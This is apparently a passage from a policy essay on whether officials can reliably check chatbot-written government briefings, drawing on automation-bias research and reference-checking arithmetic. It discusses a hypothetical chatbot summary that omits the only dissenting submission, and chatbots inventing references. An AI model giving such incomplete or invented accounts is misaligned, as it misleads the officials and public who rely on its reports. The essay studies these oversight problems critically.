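Suppose a committee of the Italian Chamber of Deputies is considering a plan to close rural bus offices and sell tickets only by phone app. It receives 60 written submissions. An official on the committee's staff has an approved chatbot summarise them in four pages. Every sentence in the summary is true, but the summary leaves out the only submission opposing the plan, which came from a charity for blind people. The official's manager corrects a date and circulates the briefing. The chair, a deputy, opens the hearing by saying that everyone who wrote in supports the plan.

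The Italian guidelines warn about this error, and someone who followed their advice on checking could have caught it by going through the submissions. But Zazoom's *Sentenze fake e dati inventati* (2026) describes the guidelines as addressed to members of parliament and their assistants. That excludes the official and her manager, who work for the Chamber, but includes the chair, who had no reason to suspect that a chatbot was involved. The July draft's disclosure rule would not have required anyone to tell him, because it covered only material meant for people outside.

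The IPU's guidelines fit the case better, because they apply to parliamentary staff and require an expert to validate the output. The manager might count as an expert on transport, but she validated only a date. The guidelines don't require the expert to read the submissions, or anyone to record who the expert was.

Italy's Law 132 probably doesn't help, since it concerns public administration, while the Chamber governs itself and a briefing is not a decision. Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't apply because a tool for summarising evidence to a committee is not on the high-risk list. Article 50(4) doesn't apply as long as the briefing stays internal. If the committee publishes the briefing as an annex to its report, Article 50(4) probably does apply, but its exemption probably does too, because the manager's correction is arguably a human review and the Chamber takes editorial responsibility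 for its reports. The public would then read the summary without a label and without the charity's objection.

Nearly all these rules support having somebody compare the summary with the submissions, but none establishes whether that should be the official, her manager or the chair. Each could reasonably think the job belonged to one of the others. The chair could settle this by refusing any briefing without a line stating who made the comparison and when.

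The outcome would be similar at Westminster, though the AI Act would not apply to a committee's own briefing there. Davies reports that the House of Lords has built a trial system for summarising the written evidence its committees receive, and that all staff groups now have guidance on the risks of using AI for such work. If a government department had written the briefing for a minister due to appear before the committee, the Playbook would apply instead. Because the Playbook addresses its requirements to "you", the department would have to work out which official was responsible for meeting them.

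## Can a named person really control the output?

Suppose the chair gets his line, and an official signs to say that she compared the summary with all 60 submissions. If something goes wrong, an inquiry will know whom to ask. Whether her signature also makes a mistake less likely depends on how well people check a machine's work, and much of the research on that is discouraging.

### Ben Green's objection

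Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and manuals that give people a role in overseeing government software. The mildest only restrict decisions that software makes alone. Others require that officials be free to overrule it, and the strictest require "meaningful" oversight, the word British data protection law now uses. Green argues that people can't reliably do what any of these policies require of them.

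A department can avoid a limit on fully automated decisions by having someone click "approve". Letting people overrule the software helps only if they judge well when to do so, and often they don't. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges readily overrule risk scores, but frequently to detain people whose scores favoured release. Explaining the software to its overseers doesn't solve the problem, because explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong.

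Green also argues that these policies legitimise faulty software. A government can praise a system for outperforming its staff and then, when critics point out the system's errors, reply that a member of staff has the final say. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The police chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, but blamed the arrest on "sloppy" investigative work, and the force disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green thinks the chief and the companies that supplied the system were more to blame than the detective.

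Most of this evidence concerns predictions and matches, which are unusually hard to check. A judge can't look up whether a defendant will commit another crime. The department bought the software because it predicts better than its staff do, and then asks the same staff to spot its bad predictions. But an official can check a reference from ChatGPT by opening the journal, which doesn't require better judgement than ChatGPT's. So the argument is weaker against a rule that someone must check citations than against a rule that someone must review risk scores. It is much stronger against a rule that someone must approve a summary, because an official can't look up whether a summary is slanted.

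However, officials handling real cases have sometimes overruled faulty output. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about possible child abuse see a computer-generated risk score for each family. For a while the software miscalculated some of the scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overruling it could require a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with what the caller had said, but a manager who receives only the finished briefing has no separate information to check it against.

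### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame despite having had little control over what the system did. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the human can protect the technology in a similar way, by absorbing the blame.

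One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the accident and had chosen to keep the reactor running. They had also told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves.

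The official with the bus-fares briefing could easily be in the same position. Her department can truthfully say that she was responsible for checking the study, but it is less likely to mention how little time it gave her. The police staff member under investigation in Birmingham may face a similar risk.

But the operators at Three Mile Island couldn't see the water level, whereas anyone at West Midlands Police could have checked a fixture list. Bill Oliver had his whole speech in front of him and nobody was hurrying him. The crumple zone describes only some of these people well, and is a poor excuse for the rest. To tell them apart, an inquiry would have to ask whether the person could have found the error with the time and sources available, and whether anyone would have listened. Adding a name to a document doesn't settle either question, and it can make Elish's problem worse by giving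 an organisation a convenient person to blame.

### Officials, teachers and bankers

Psychologists first described automation bias in aviation. The best-known test of it among officials is a set of three Dutch experiments that Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published in 2023. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, including the 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment.

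In the second experiment, participants more readily accepted a low prediction when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, regardless of the prediction's source. The civil servants did not show this pattern. The researchers suggest that a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to police childcare benefits, had made officials more cautious. If so, officials can learn to distrust software.

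A study in Greece found a larger effect. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 teachers a pupil's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10 and told them that either a colleague or an AI system had awarded it. Each of the five answers was labelled right or wrong, so a teacher could easily work out that the fair mark was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. When the mark was too harsh and supposedly came from a colleague, the teachers' own marks were on average about 1.4 points away from the fair one. When it supposedly came from AI, the gap was 22 per cent larger. When the mark was too generous, it made no significant difference whether teachers were told it came from a colleague or from AI.

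This is bad news for someone like Maria, whose mistaken benefit refusal was also a harsh error. The gaps are also worryingly large. The original mark was three points out, and even the teachers who thought they were correcting a colleague removed only about half of that error on average, with the answer key in front of them. Many of these teachers were presumably public employees, but marking a short invented exercise is very different from approving a policy paper.

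In a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system that was either fair or discriminatory. The professionals followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases, whether or not it was biased. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The participants worked in private-sector human resources and banking, but an official would face the same difficulty, because discrimination shows up across hundreds of decisions and a reviewer sees them one at a time.

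Experience helps people catch an AI's mistakes, but not enough to rely on. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. An official who has received ten good briefings in a row from a chatbot is likely to trust the eleventh in much the same way.

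### People checking a chatbot's text

Most government work with chatbots involves pages of prose rather than a short score or mark. The closest experiment to a manager approving a draft comes from medicine. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues. Twenty primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors.

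Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with each error. They sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unchanged. Medical Economics reported that all but one of the doctors sent at least one reply containing an error. Yet 75 per cent of them considered the drafts safe. The doctors caught only about three errors in ten, even though they were experts reading short, realistic documents on their own subject.

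Checking can work much better than that. *For the record*, a review of software for writing clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. The most likely reason for the difference is that someone checking a dictated note can compare it with the recording or their memory of what they said, while Biro's doctors had no dictation to compare the drafts with. The paper adds that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there.

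Arguing with the chatbot is not a reliable substitute. In the experiments in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who questioned a chatbot about its answer moved towards that answer less when it was wrong, and some got the chatbot to contradict itself. But there was no evidence that they ended up more accurate than the chatbot on its own. The chatbot was a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and today's models would probably defend a wrong answer more skilfully. Reading the model's reasoning does not seem to help either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, which used real hospital admission records, doctors who received a misleading answer often did no better or did worse on their second attempt, and seeing the model's reasoning did not correct this.

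None of these experiments tested how public officials handle a chatbot's briefing. The Dutch civil servants and the Pennsylvania hotline staff were judging predictions, and the participants who had realistic text were doctors rather than officials. The effects in government offices would probably be in the same direction as those in medicine, though the rates could be quite different.

### A reviewer and 67 references

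A list of 67 references, like South Africa's, has a 49 per cent chance of containing a fake if 1 per cent of references are false and nobody checks them. Now add a reviewer who catches a share c of the false ones. A reference is false and gets past her with probability 0.01 × (1 − c), so the chance that at least one fake survives is

1 − (1 − 0.01 × (1 − c))^67

If she catches 80 per cent, this is about 13 per cent. The table shows the results for other catch rates, and the results if 20 per cent of the references are false, as they might be in a list pasted straight from a chatbot.

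| False references the reviewer catches | Chance that a fake survives if 1% are false | Chance that a fake survives if 20% are false |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | Almost certain |
| 30% | 38% | Almost certain |
| 50% | 29% | Almost certain |
| 80% | 13% | 94% |
| 95% | 3% | 49% |
| 99% | 1% | 13% |

A reviewer who did as well as Biro's doctors would reduce the risk only from 49 to 38 per cent. If the author had pasted in a list without checking it, she would have to catch 95 per cent of the fakes to bring the risk down to the roughly even chance that a fairly careful author starts with. Review can't make up for an author who checked nothing, unless the reviewer more or less redoes the author's work.

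A second reviewer who also catches 80 per cent of errors would reduce the 13 per cent to under 3, but only by checking independently. If the second reviewer assumes that the first has already opened the sources, the figure stays at 13 per cent. Several readers of the minister's briefing made this kind of assumption.

The figures in the table are for a reviewer who strikes out the fakes she finds and accepts the rest of the list. She can do much better by sending the whole document back as soon as she finds one. If a chatbot invents a fifth of its references, the list will typically contain 13 fakes, and a reviewer with only a 30 per cent chance of noticing each one would still find at least one 99 times in 100. This rule has no advantage when the list contains a single fake, and it works only if the reviewer is free to reject the document.

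### Does checking use up the time saved?

The practical objection is that proper checking would use up all the time officials save by using chatbots. The British government's largest trial of Copilot, with 20,000 officials in late 2024, put the saving at 26 minutes a day. Looking up 67 references at five minutes each takes more than five and a half hours, or nearly 13 days' worth of that saving. Looking up the three sources in a two-page briefing takes 15 minutes, which still leaves the official slightly ahead.

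The 26 minutes may also be an overestimate, because the officials estimated it themselves. A smaller trial at the Department for Business and Trade at about the same time found no robust evidence that Copilot had made the department more productive. Medical studies suggest how both findings could be right. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. Many clinicians felt less burdened, but the measured time savings were inconsistent and nearly every draft needed editing. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary detail in the drafts can leave doctors with more editing. In one simulation described in *For the record*, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes correcting each draft note.

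Universities have had the same problem with marking. In a British trial, a human had to oversee any AI marking of students' work. Initial results suggest that marking this way may not save academics any time in the long run, according to Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking 'complex', trial finds* (2026).

Checking often does take up the time a chatbot saves, as the objection says, but that doesn't justify skipping it. Someone who writes a briefing unaided reads the sources while writing it. A chatbot saves time partly by removing that reading, and an official who never does it produces a worse briefing in less time. Chatbots therefore probably save little time on documents that are mostly references, and more on tidying prose the official has already researched.

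A spot check is a reasonable compromise for long documents. Looking up ten references chosen at random from 67 takes 50 minutes. If 13 are fake, the reviewer has a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one and can then send the document back. If only one is fake, she has a 15 per cent chance of finding it. A spot check will therefore usually expose an author who checked nothing, but will probably miss an occasional slip.

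### Four remedies and the evidence for them

The most direct evidence supports checking every source at its origin. An American lawyer exposed the health department's footnotes on "body literacy" this way, and journalists found most of the other fakes by the same method. Software can do part of this work, as Rao and colleagues' link-checking tool did, but it is much worse at judging whether a statement is true. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) tested models as hallucination detectors and found them moderately capable of noticing factual errors but considerably worse at locating and correcting them. Extended reasoning and access to outside sources helped only in part.

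A person therefore still has to check each sentence against its source, and departments could make that easier by having authors attach the relevant page. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of research in medical education, people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. A reviewer who has the page at hand has less reason to accept the chatbot's output unchecked.

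Records of AI use are very useful for finding out what went wrong, as the lack of them in the Birmingham case showed. It is less certain that they prevent errors. Knowing that a chatbot wrote a passage may not make readers more careful with it. The Greek teachers were less likely to correct a harsh mark when they thought AI had given it. Suvanto and colleagues cite a similar worry that readers may miss errors in parliamentary texts even when the author has disclosed the use of AI.

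A specific warning may work better than a label. In an experiment reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93 per cent of participants who had received information about AI errors later said they had noticed some, compared with 82 per cent of those who had received none. Noticing an error is only the first step in correcting it, but the next reader of a record with the note "Copilot supplied these four references and nobody has opened them" would at least know where to start.

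Giving reviewers more time has indirect support. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research suggesting that time pressure and complicated tasks may increase overreliance on software. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested various prompts asking people to reflect before they reviewed AI-generated plans and drafts, some with planted errors. Most differences between the prompts in how often people accepted faulty drafts were not statistically significant. The result in *Confirmation bias* was more promising. Participants who saw arguments for both possible answers were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. A manager could apply this by asking the official for the best evidence against the briefing's main claim.

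The power to refuse is harder to assess. Green points out that judges already have this power and often use it badly. But refusing a document because a source doesn't exist takes much less judgement than overruling a prediction about a defendant. The calculation above suggests that such refusals would stop the worst documents even when the reviewer is mediocre.

Research on accountability offers some support for naming a person. In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people working with an automated aid showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability can therefore change behaviour, at least when people know about it beforehand and it concerns accuracy, but an official who answers mainly for meeting the deadline has an incentive to sign quickly.

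That experiment concerned the people doing the task. A different remedy is to make managers answer for the process, mainly because they control it. They set the deadline, decide how many documents one person must review, and can usually get the software withdrawn or restricted. Green would go further and put the burden on the institution. Before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to publish its reasons and its evidence that people can oversee the algorithm effectively, and then win public approval. This would be excessive for a chatbot that tidies up briefings, but requiring evidence is sensible at any scale.

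This requirement would also take little work to meet. Biro's experiment used 20 doctors and 18 short messages. A department could put a few invented references into test drafts, send them through the normal approval process and count how many remained in the approved versions. If managers caught only three in ten, the department would know that their approval was a weak check on such errors. It could then repeat the test with an extra hour per document to see whether they caught more.
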